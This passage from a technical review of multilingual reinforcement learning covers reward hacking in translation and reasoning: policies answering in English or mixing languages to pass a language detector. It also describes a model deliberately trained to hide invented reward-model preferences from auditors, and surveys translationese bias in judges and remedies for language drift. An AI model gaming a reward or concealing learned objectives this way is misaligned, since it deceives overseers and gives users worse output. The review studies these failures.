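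One source sentence described how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, with many now working from home. After GRPO training, the model responded in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A model trained with the researchers' own method, MO-GRPO, wrote a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. That translation was also poor, describing people as working from "homework". The English response still earned the higher total reward, 1.56 against 1.09, despite being in the wrong language.

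Neither score was designed to check the language. A Japanese readability formula is not meaningful for English text, and the BLEURT score was only 0.12 lower for an output that was not a translation.

To measure the overall effect, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with the original model's:

| Llama-3.2-3B, English to Japanese | BLEURT | jReadability | Wins against original |
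|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Optimising for readability did not always make the translations worse overall. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, GRPO also raised readability and lowered BLEURT, but the judge still preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

### Why the reward that varies more dominates

GRPO calculates the advantage from the total of the rewards, so the advantage correlates with each reward exactly as strongly as the total does. For very large groups, Ichihara and colleagues proved that

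Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where A is the advantage, σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ.

In a simulation, the researchers used two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so by the theorem their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. An output's advantage then depends almost entirely on the reward with the larger standard deviation. In the Sarashina run, readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores throughout training.

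The theorem also explains how a reward can fall rather than just be neglected. Suppose the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, so that outputs that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Their covariance is −1.5 and the total has a standard deviation of about 4.8, so the first reward's correlation with the advantage is (1 − 1.5)/4.8, or −0.10. Training would then slightly favour outputs that score worse on the first reward. The researchers measured a negative correlation between BLEURT and readability during MO-GRPO training, which may help explain why BLEURT fell under GRPO.

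MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ)

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the example with a negative correlation, both rewards would have a correlation of 0.59 with the advantage. Multiplying a reward by ten no longer increases its influence.

### Separate scaling or a language penalty?

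The Chinese experiment compared this repair with a simpler one. The rewards were BLEURT and TRank, a readability measure for several languages. In a second version, the researchers changed TRank to give a large penalty to any output that a language detector did not label as Chinese. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with both versions:

| Training | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Wins, no penalty | Wins, with penalty |
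|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Ordinary GRPO with a language penalty did about as well in the judge's comparisons as MO-GRPO without one (71.5% and 71.7%), and it kept to Chinese more reliably. The main fault was therefore the missing language check. MO-GRPO's separate scaling reduced the reward the model could gain by exploiting that fault but did not remove it. Combining separate scaling with the penalty gave the best results, though they were only slightly better than with the penalty alone.

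Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Models trained with it switched languages as often as those trained with GRPO, so the exploit did not require the division. Both methods add the raw rewards, which lets the reward with the wider range dominate.

If eight translations are almost equally readable, MO-GRPO gives trivial differences in readability as much influence as real differences in accuracy, much as GRPO amplifies a small bonus in a tied group. Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, calculated in advance from older translation data. This would avoid the problem and worked almost as well on Japanese without signs of reward hacking, but the right scale varies between kinds of text.

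The researchers acknowledge that they used no human judges and that designers do not always want equal influence. The language figures also come from the same kind of detector as the penalty, so they could miss mixed text.

### Mixed reasoning that passes a language check

A language check can itself become something for the policy to exploit. The reasoning method M-Thinker had a strict one from the start. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, designed it to make models reason and answer in the user's language without losing accuracy. A response receives

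- −1 if its format is wrong, or if a detector finds any language other than the user's in the reasoning or the answer
- 0 if it passes those checks but the answer is wrong
- 1 + a if it passes them and the answer is correct

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, sets the value of a between 0 and 1 by comparing the intermediate results in the reasoning with those in a correct English solution that the policy wrote to the same problem. This is meant to transfer the model's English reasoning ability to the other language. A correct answer can earn up to twice as much reward if its reasoning closely matches the English solution. A correct answer that fails the language check earns less than a wrong answer that passes it.

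The language reward worked almost perfectly by the developers' own measure. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and in those languages 99.5% and 99.4% of responses, respectively, were consistent with the language of the question. Without the language reward, the smaller model's consistency was 0%. The 2026 conference version of *Think Natively* adds a model with 4 billion parameters and again reports nearly 100% consistency. Consistency was not this high in every language outside the training set. In Arabic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's consistency was 33.3% after the first round of training and 11.0% after the second.

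However, Zhang and colleagues measured consistency using the same detector that they had used in the reward. If training had taught the models to write mixtures that pass the detector, this evaluation would not show it.

Wang and colleagues found such mixtures when they reproduced M-Thinker on different base models. One is the Thai response described earlier, about fractions with terminating decimals. One of its lines starts with the Thai for "condition", continues with the Chinese for "must", and ends with the English "factors into" and a formula. The detector still labelled the response as Thai with near certainty, and the final answer, 202, is correct. The response could therefore earn full credit for accuracy and pass the language check, even though a Thai reader would find it very hard to follow.

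To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues counted responses that were correct and had at least a given share of their reasoning steps in the target language. They varied that threshold for M-Thinker, for a method with a small bonus for the language of the whole response but no judge, and for their own method. The results below are averages over five languages on MMATH. The figures match those for the 8-billion-parameter models:

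| Required share of steps | M-Thinker | Language bonus, no judge | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38.2% | 31.6% | 37.9% |
| 90% | 34.0% | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| 95% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 34.3% |

M-Thinker ranks first at the loosest threshold and last at the strictest. About 40% of its responses that count as successful at the 80% threshold no longer do at 95%, which means that between 5% and 20% of the steps in those failing responses were not in the target language. For the method without a judge, the share is only about 14%.

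According to Wang and colleagues, mixing languages increases the reward from the judge because the policy can match the English solution more easily when it reasons in English or Chinese. The detector requires only enough Thai to label the whole response as Thai, so once a response passes, replacing more of its English with Thai doesn't increase the reward. This kind of pass/fail check therefore trains the policy to satisfy the detector, and the rest of the reward determines what the policy does beyond that point.

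The comparison does not isolate the judge's effect, because the two methods also use different language rewards. The pattern also varies by language. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, M-Thinker kept 92.0% of its Korean reasoning steps in Korean, slightly more than the 89.7% for the method without a judge. In Thai, it kept only 81.8%, compared with 96.9% for the other method. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of M-Thinker without the judge and found almost the same consistency (99.2%), but their detector would have missed the kind of mixing at issue. Applying a step-level check to both versions of M-Thinker would be a better test.

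That check would also show whether the original M-Thinker models mixed languages. The near-100% figure and the fall from 38.2% to 22.9% can both be correct, because they come from different base models and different measures.

This case is also less harmful than the translation failures. Before reinforcement learning, 16.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses were correct and had at least 90% of their steps in the target language. After M-Thinker training, 22.9% were correct and met a stricter 95% threshold. The model improved at what its designers wanted, so the result does not meet the outcome test from Laidlaw and colleagues. Wang and colleagues still call it reward hacking, which is true in a narrower sense, because some of the reward came from text the language check should have rejected. They fix this with the step-level check described earlier.

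### Preferences that researchers taught on purpose

The exploits described so far work in much the same way in any language, but a policy could also learn a different way to earn high scores from the grader in each one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a model with such habits to test whether auditors could find them. The researchers taught the model 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

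Nine of the claims concern responses in a particular language. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to German responses that ask the user for a tip, Portuguese ones with many exclamation marks, and Spanish ones that contain a colour word, and lower scores to formal language in Japanese and English loanwords in Hindi. An overly strict language-consistency reward might similarly train a model to avoid English loanwords in Hindi, although everyday Hindi often includes English words.

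The experiment shows that a model can learn language-specific exploits when researchers deliberately teach them. It is not evidence that reinforcement learning would produce them without that teaching.

It does suggest that such habits would be hard to find by testing in English. Kocher and colleagues measured which tokens an open replication of the model had become more likely to write than the original model. On general web text, they found traces of at least a third of the 52 claims. Colour words, which point to the claim about Spanish, appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

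## Do multilingual judges push models toward translationese?

A reward can also favour translationese, text that stays in the target language but reads like a translation. Some judges prefer translationese to human writing, most often in lower-resource languages. No published experiment appears to show that training a policy against these judges makes it write more translationese, and the closest test, in Norwegian, found no such effect.

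### What a language check misses

Translationese often has the word order of the source language, literally translated idioms and a narrower vocabulary than original writing. *Lost in Literalism* gives the example of a German sentence about amplifiers that a model translated as "wait with an authenticity that is absolutely staggering". The German verb *aufwarten mit* means "to offer", but it contains *warten*, "to wait". A language detector would not flag the translation, since every word is English.

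A grammar check can miss translationese too. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) shows a Chinese school essay in which Llama-3.1 wrote a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced". The sentence is grammatical, but Chinese uses the passive much less than English does. A reward based on a grammar parser, like the one in *SAGA* (2026) for Nordic languages, might therefore accept such a sentence.

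One such sentence proves little, so Guo and colleagues compared large collections of model and human text. Their first measure is the divergence between the two vocabularies. If P and Q are the word frequencies in human and model text, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The second measure compares the grammatical structures of the sentences. Lower values on both measures mean more natural text. For Chinese descriptions of Wikipedia topics, Llama-3.1 scored 33.3 on vocabulary and 10.3 on grammar, while two samples of human text compared with each other scored 25.9 and 2.9. Some of the excess seems to reflect English influence. The pronoun-auxiliary-verb pattern, as in "he was named", occurred 175 times per 40,000 word sequences in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. But Llama's English also differed from human English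 in grammar (16.8, against 3.5 between human samples), so the measures detect machine style as well as translationese.

### Do judges prefer back-translated text?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested judges in 30 languages, ten in each of three tiers of available data. They took 200 items per language from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each item, the judge chose between a human reference and a back-translation, which the researchers made by machine-translating the reference into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%, and the judge saw them in both orders. The researchers defined the severity of the bias as

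severity = items where the machine version wins in both orders / items where the same version wins in both orders

If a judge chose the same version both times on 150 items, and chose the machine version on 30 of them, the severity would be 20%. It would be 50% for a judge with no preference.

GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The most detailed figures come from a harder version of the test, in which the machine text also contains an error, such as a false fact. Zhang and colleagues ran this version on Belebele, on open-ended questions (Aya) and on news summaries (XL-Sum). The table gives average severity for a Qwen3 judge before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after training with the researchers' method, DIBJudge.

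| Test | Language tier | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | High | 8.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Belebele | Middle | 9.1% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Belebele | Low | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| Aya | High | 9.1% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Aya | Middle | 11.1% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Aya | Low | 27.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| XL-Sum | High | 7.1% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| XL-Sum | Middle | 9.5% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
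| XL-Sum | Low | 17.2% | 16.8% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe judges as systematically favouring machine-translated text, but these figures support a weaker claim. Even in Yoruba, the worst case, the untrained judge chose the machine version 47.2% of the time, slightly less often than the human version. Choosing the machine version is always a mistake because that version is wrong, but the mistake may have nothing to do with style. In two of the three published examples, the faulty version keeps the human wording and changes only the facts. A judge that misses more errors in Yoruba than in English would produce the same rise across the tiers without preferring translationese.

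The researchers also built pairs in which both versions are correct. These pairs are a better test of style, but the paper's tables of results by language don't include them.

A judge may also fail to detect differences in naturalness, in which case it would not push the policy toward or away from translationese. M-RewardBench, the benchmark from Gureja and colleagues, includes pairs of translations that human translators rated. From English to German, the ten best graders on this task chose the better translation 82% to 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart, but only 55% to 69% of the time when they were close. The ratings cover quality in general, so this is only indirect evidence about translationese.

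### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges mistake two properties of translated text for quality. One is closeness to English inside the model. They measured it by comparing a text's internal representation at each layer with the average representation of English text. The other is predictability given an English version of the same text. A literal translation follows the English closely, so a model that has seen the English can guess the next word more easily. For each pair, they calculated

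closeness gap = closeness to English of the human text − closeness of the machine text

surprise ratio = surprise at the machine text / surprise at the human text

where surprise is the average negative log-probability per token, given the English version. The judge chose the machine text more often when the closeness gap was low, meaning that the machine text was nearer to English. When the machine text won, its surprise ratio also tended to be lower.

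These are correlations, because the researchers did not change one property while holding the others fixed. A literal translation may also use simpler words, and the judge could be favouring those. The evidence on closeness is also inconsistent. An appendix reports that ordinary judges chose translated text more often as the gap rose, the opposite of the main result. It describes the gap as a difference in structure between a translation and its source, so the two analyses may have used the same name for different quantities.

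*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) offers some support for the idea about predictability. Without preceding sentences as context, eight open models favoured the human wording over a machine translation in only 34% to 44% of cases. Adding context usually raised that share, but only one model, a version of Llama from AI Sweden, ever passed 50%.

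*Lost in Literalism* suggests the opposite for translations into Chinese and English. Texts in which expert translators marked more translationese tended to be less probable under Llama-3.1-8B. That study measured probability without the source text, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied an English version. Both results could be true, because a phrase like "wait with an authenticity" is strange English but easy to predict from the German.

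### How DIBJudge tries to remove the bias

DIBJudge trains a judge to keep signs of translation out of its decision:

1. An encoder turns the input into two internal representations, one for the judgment and one for the bias.
2. The judge uses only the first to reach its verdict. A compression penalty discourages this representation from keeping information that the verdict does not need.
3. Two extra training tasks teach the second representation to capture closeness to English and predictability. The judge does not use this representation after training.
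4. A penalty on correlations between the two representations discourages the first from carrying the same signs of translation.

The training loss adds these parts together:

L = L_verdict + β L_compression + γ L_bias + λ L_overlap

To see whether the separation worked, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine-translated text using each representation. The classifier was right 96.1% of the time with the bias representation, 50.3% with the judgment representation (no better than guessing), and 82.4% with the representation from an ordinary fine-tuned judge.

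The severity figures in the table also fell, but on all three tests ordinary fine-tuning reduced severity by the smallest percentage in low-resource languages, where the bias was worst. On Belebele, severity fell by 84% in high-resource languages and by only 17% in low-resource ones.

DIBJudge did not lose accuracy in exchange. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for mR3, a judge with the same base model and training data. Most of that benchmark consists of Google translations, so it is a weak test of how a judge treats native writing. MM-Eval, which prioritizes material from native speakers, is a better test, and DIBJudge scored 87.5% on it, compared with 85.3% for mR3.

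In a separate test, leaving out both extra training tasks raised severity from 14.7% to 42.1%. This makes the two proposed causes more plausible, but one of the tasks uses back-translated text, as the bias test does, so the second representation may learn to recognise back-translation in general. Severity stayed between 14% and 18% when the researchers made the training text with seven different translation systems, so the representation does not depend on the quirks of one system.

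### Is back-translation a fair stand-in for a model's own writing?

Back-translation translates a finished text twice, which can introduce mistakes and odd word choices that a policy answering a question in Yoruba would never produce. One of Zhang and colleagues' Chinese examples has literary words in place of ordinary ones, such as 乃 for "is". This does not resemble the English-influenced Chinese that Guo and colleagues found in Llama's output. The human references are imperfect too, since most of them must be translations: Belebele contains the same passages in 122 language varieties.

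An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that back-translations share some faults with models' own writing. They used DPO to improve the Chinese of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. In each training pair, a person had written the better response, and the worse one was the same text after a language model had translated it into English and back. Training made the models' new answers more natural, which should not have happened if back-translations shared none of the models' own faults.

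On open-ended questions, Llama's grammatical divergence fell from 12.2 to 9.4 or 9.8, depending on which model had made the back-translations. Qwen2's fell from 12.3 to 10.8 or 11.2. The effect on vocabulary was smaller, and in one essay-writing run Llama's vocabulary became slightly less natural. The models may have improved by imitating the human responses rather than by avoiding the back-translated ones. No human readers confirmed the gains, because the annotators Guo and colleagues tried to use found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts.

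### What translated training data does without a judge

A model's translationese after training may come from its fine-tuning data rather than from the reward. Developers often teach a model to follow instructions in a lower-resource language by fine-tuning it on machine-translated answers, and the model can copy the style of those answers.

For *Lost in Literalism*, expert translators examined 500 training examples in each of two translation directions. They marked more than a fifth of the text as unnatural in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the reference translations and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. When experts ranked three versions of the model from best (1) to worst (3), polishing improved the average rank from 2.3 to 1.4 in Chinese and from 2.3 to 1.7 in English. Training on fresh GPT-4 translations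 helped much less, with ranks of 2.2 and 2.0, so the gain came mainly from the polishing, not just from using GPT-4.

The study did not examine reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of a reward, an experiment has to keep translated answers out of the training data or use the same ones in every run.

### Training in Norwegian against judges that write poorly

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) came close to such an experiment in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had already learned Norwegian from a large amount of text, and briefly trained it on 1,000 English conversations. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian responses. Mistral Nemo, which writes rather unnatural Norwegian, scored the general quality of these responses without being told to reward fluency. They fine-tuned another copy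 on machine translations of human-written English answers to the same prompts.

Five native speakers compared the models' responses to 100 prompts. The reinforcement learning model had a win rate of 67.5% against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against its own judge. The policy therefore did not pick up the judge's poor Norwegian.

The researchers repeated the training with seven other judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which agreed with the native speakers 85.5% of the time when they had a clear preference. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but the policies trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. There was almost no correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's (0.067).

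Translated data had a clearer effect than the choice of judge. The model fine-tuned on translations scored 85.7, and using weaker translation systems lowered the score to as low as 68.2. Even translating the 1,000 introductory conversations into Norwegian reduced fluency after reinforcement learning from 94.2 to 91.0.

Samuel and colleagues think fluency stayed high because the policy learned only from its own samples, which were already fluent. This fits their algorithm, in which, as in GRPO, a judge that scores translationese higher can reinforce it only if some responses to a prompt contain more of it than others. In one run, fluency rose from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 updates and then stayed there. It rose because the model answered in English less often, not because its Norwegian improved.

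This is good evidence that a judge does not have to write well to train a model that does. It is weaker evidence about translationese bias, because the researchers did not measure which style the judges preferred. A judge can write awkward Norwegian and still recognise the more natural of two answers. The policy also had unusually good training in Norwegian. In Yoruba or Amharic, where judges made more mistakes in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a policy's responses may vary more in naturalness, which would give a biased judge more chances to reward translationese.

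Other studies of preference training do not settle the question. Dang and colleagues, for example, measured their gains in 23 languages using an LLM judge's overall comparisons, not a separate measure of naturalness.

### An experiment that would decide it

Guo and colleagues show that preference training can change how natural a model's text is. A judge that consistently chose the back-translated response would reverse the labels in their training pairs, and DPO might then make the model's Chinese less natural. But a policy's own responses to one prompt probably differ less from each other than a human text differs from its back-translation.

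Before any training, researchers could therefore sample several of the policy's responses to each of many Amharic prompts, have native speakers rank them for naturalness, and check whether the judge scores the less natural ones higher when they are equally correct. If it doesn't, its bias on back-translations is unlikely to matter for that policy, at least early in training.

If it does, the next step would be to train two copies of the policy on the same prompts, using two judges that recognise correct answers equally well but only one of which prefers translationese. A judge trained with ordinary fine-tuning and one trained with DIBJudge could be a starting pair, although they would first have to be matched for accuracy. Neither copy of the policy should see translated answers, and each run should be repeated several times. Native speakers who do not know which judge was used would then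 compare responses from before and after training. If the responses became less natural only under the biased judge, while the rewards from that judge rose, its preference would be the cause.

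## Which remedies keep the requested language, and what do they cost?

Developers can keep a policy in the requested language fairly reliably, but doing so usually lowers accuracy. When researchers trained models to stay in the requested language, accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. When they forced a language on a finished model without training it to reason in that language, accuracy fell by as much as 39 points.

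### Rewarding the requested language

The most direct remedy adds the missing language check to the reward. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its developers rewarded the successor model for the share of its reasoning in the target language:

language reward = target-language words / all words

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower. The developers accepted that loss because people find the resulting text easier to read.

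*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a smaller reward for keeping the language consistent. In early experiments, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated 10% of their English training problems into six languages. A classifier identified the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, ignoring formulas and code, and the model earned a bonus of 0.1 if all three matched. The developers say the model then followed the user's language with little code-switching, even in other languages, but they give no figures.

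On translated AIME 2024 problems, the larger Magistral model scored between 63.7% and 69.3%, compared with 73.6% in English. This gap does not isolate the bonus's effect on accuracy, because the model may also have understood the translated questions less well. The developers note that the original model had a roughly similar gap, and they report no scores for a version trained without the bonus.

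Language rewards differ in how much weight they give to language relative to correctness. The table compares six, including the strict reward that Zhang and colleagues used for M-Thinker. It assumes that each response is correctly formatted and entirely in one language. The last column shows how accurate target-language reasoning must be to earn the same average reward as English reasoning that is always correct.

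| Reward | Correct, target language | Correct, English | Wrong, target language | Wrong, English | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (if a correct answer earns 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| *Magistral* | 1.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| *LANG* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
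| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues added a language bonus of 0.1 to the correctness-only training that had removed nearly all target-language reasoning. With the bonus, their 4-billion-parameter model kept 90% to 97% of its reasoning steps in the target language, even though it was much more accurate in English. GRPO's scaling may explain why such a small bonus was enough, since it turns even a small bonus into a full-strength update when every response in a group is correct.

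That explanation does not work for Magistral, whose developers divided advantages by the standard deviation across a large batch of problems. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, two of them earn the bonus, and the batch has a standard deviation of 0.4. Those two responses get an advantage of about 0.19, compared with 1.73 under ordinary GRPO. Magistral's prompt also included an instruction to write in the user's language, which may have helped.

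### Comparing remedies on one model

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tried several remedies on its Ukrainian run, in which Llama-3.2-3B had switched to English. Two of them changed the reward. The proportion reward added up to 0.5, depending on the share of Ukrainian words. The threshold reward added 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the response had more than ten words. The length condition was meant to stop the model from earning the reward with a very short answer. A third remedy, the resampling test described earlier, replaced mostly English responses.

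Other runs kept the original reward but made sampling less random. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If a model had only two ways to begin, an English one with a probability of 5% and a Ukrainian one with 95%, a temperature of 0.8 would reduce the English share to about 2.5%. Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. At a setting of 0.8, the model chooses from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%, and the English opening would fall outside that set.

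The last two runs mixed the Ukrainian problems with the same problems in other languages. The table shows results on Ukrainian problems, with the values before training calculated from the reported changes:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
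| Proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | | |
| Threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | | |
| Resampling | 63.8% | 88.0% | | |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| Top-p 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

In seven of these runs, the model kept reasoning in Ukrainian and ended with a GSM8K accuracy between 62% and 66%. The test has about 1,300 problems, so each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and most of the differences between remedies are too small to interpret. Because very different remedies gave similar results, the loss of accuracy probably comes mainly from reasoning in Ukrainian rather than from the method used to enforce it.

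On GSM8K, these runs still achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement from training on correctness alone. On MATH500, whose problems are harder and were not used in training, the sampling changes left accuracy within two points of its starting value, and the four-language mix lowered it.

In the researchers' own results, a sampling temperature of 0.8 preserved as much Ukrainian as the proportion reward, with accuracy three points higher, although they write that the sampling changes did less well than a language reward. This remedy's weakness is that English responses still receive higher rewards. In the simplified equation for drift given earlier, halving a small initial share of English roughly doubles the time before the switch, so longer training might still cause one.

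It is unclear why four languages helped when two did not. The English and Chinese problems may have taught the model to match the language of the prompt. The model may also have drifted less because fewer of its updates used Ukrainian problems.

Supervised fine-tuning also preserved the language. Qwen-2.5 1.5B had switched to English when trained with GRPO on Korean problems, but fine-tuning on the same problems kept at least 94% of its words in Korean. The fine-tuned model scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 30.9% on MATH500, compared with 47.5% and 46.7% for the GRPO model. When a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs was given more GRPO on Korean problems, its share of Korean words fell steeply rather than recovering.

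### Raising the language requirement gradually

A model may switch to the target language before it can reason well in it. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this with progressive code-switching, which uses mixed-language reasoning as an intermediate stage:

1. Translate 30% of the lines in some English solutions into the target language, and fine-tune the policy on these mixed solutions along with ordinary English ones.
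2. Train with GRPO. A correct response earns the extra 0.1 only if the share of its steps in the target language reaches a threshold, τ, which starts at 10%.
3. Every 40 updates, check the correct responses. If at least 90% of them reach τ, raise it by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%.

The share in the second step is the step-level language consistency (SLC) introduced earlier. When nearly every correct response passes the threshold, they all earn the same bonus, which cancels out in the advantage. Raising τ makes the bonus matter again. Reaching 95% takes nine increases, and a run of 600 updates allows at most fifteen checks.

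A KL penalty against the starting model slowed the language change. The researchers therefore replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL term exceeded 0.2. Performance dropped substantially without the penalty and these replacements.

The table gives averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai on MMATH. "Both" is the share of responses that were correct and had at least 90% of their steps in the target language.

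| Training | Accuracy, 4B | Both, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Both, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.9% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Bonus for the language of the whole response | 26.8% | 20.2% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker | 35.2% | 23.4% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Progressive code-switching | 33.0% | 32.3% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, the simple bonus lowered accuracy by 6 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger one. Progressive code-switching did not lower accuracy in the smaller model and lowered it by about 2 points in the larger one. On an easier benchmark, its advantage over the simple bonus shrank for the larger model, which met both conditions in 77.1% of responses with progressive code-switching and 74.2% with the simple bonus. The advantage grew for the smaller model, where the rates were 71.0% and 48.6%.

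The methods also differed in their starting data. The models trained with the simple bonus had first learned from another model's solutions in the target languages, which left some of them prone to repetition. The larger of these models also did worse on English problems, scoring 39.8% compared with 45.0% for progressive code-switching. It had no reason to change language on those problems, so language switching can't explain all of the difference between the methods.

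A further experiment removed only the rising threshold. Correct responses instead earned

r = 1 + 0.1 × SLC

With this dense reward, the model adopted the target language faster, but its accuracy was lower throughout training and only slightly better than with the simple bonus. The gradual schedule therefore seems to account for much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues think the dense reward made the model switch languages before it had transferred its English reasoning ability. GRPO's scaling may have contributed, because when all the responses are correct, it amplifies even small differences in the dense reward. A threshold has no effect if all the responses pass it.

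### Giving hints in the target language

*LANG* tackles a problem with strict language rewards. Its reward is 1 only if the answer, format and language are all right. A policy that reasons badly in Thai may therefore get zero for every response in a group and learn nothing from it. To make success more likely, the method adds the beginning of a solution in the target language to the prompt. At update t, the share of the solution included is

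p = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

The hint shrinks from the whole solution at the start to half of it midway and nothing at update T. The method can also remove hints earlier for languages in which the policy often finds a solution. It estimates how often this happens from the share of problems with at least one positive advantage. When every response solves a problem, all its advantages are zero and it does not count, so the share can be low because the problems are either too easy or too hard.

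With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28.6% of responses on MMATH were both correct and in the right language. GRPO reached 26.3% with a language reward and 3.3% without one. The hints helped most in some of the model's weaker languages. Thai rose from 23.6% to 28.5%, while Chinese fell from 24.7% to 22.5%.

The paper's headline 24.1% improvement on MMATH is a relative gain averaged over four models, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the baseline is plain GRPO or GRPO with a language reward. The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Averaged across two benchmarks, the relative gain over GRPO with a language reward was 41.1% for Llama-3.1-8B but 4.9% for Qwen2.5-32B.

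Hints cannot replace the language reward. Without that reward, the MMATH result fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Keeping the hints throughout training lowered the result from 28.6% to 10.1%, because the model had learned to depend on them. The quality of the hints mattered less, because solutions from GPT-4o-mini worked almost as well as those from DeepSeek-R1.

### Why do estimates of the cost differ?

Dobler and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance across nine models and eleven languages. Reasoning in English outperformed reasoning in the prompt's language by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, with larger gaps in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The language bonus in these runs was worth half as much as a correct answer.

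Qi and colleagues had earlier found losses of 10 points or more. Dobler and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training, because Qi's team controlled the language of existing models with little or no training in that language. Huang and colleagues (2026) also found losses of up to 10 points in Chinese and German, but they combined a language reward with prompts that forced the language.

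Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested Qi and colleagues' technique of beginning the model's reasoning with "Okay" in the user's language. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, this raised the target-language share of Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 19.5% to 92.5%, averaged over five languages, but lowered its accuracy from 64.9% to 25.9%. Asking for the language in the prompt barely changed the share. A model of the same size trained with progressive code-switching reached 73.9% accuracy with 96.9% of its steps in the target language. The 4,096-token limit may exaggerate the accuracy loss from the "Okay" opening, since reasoning in languages such as Thai can take more tokens and be cut off before the answer.

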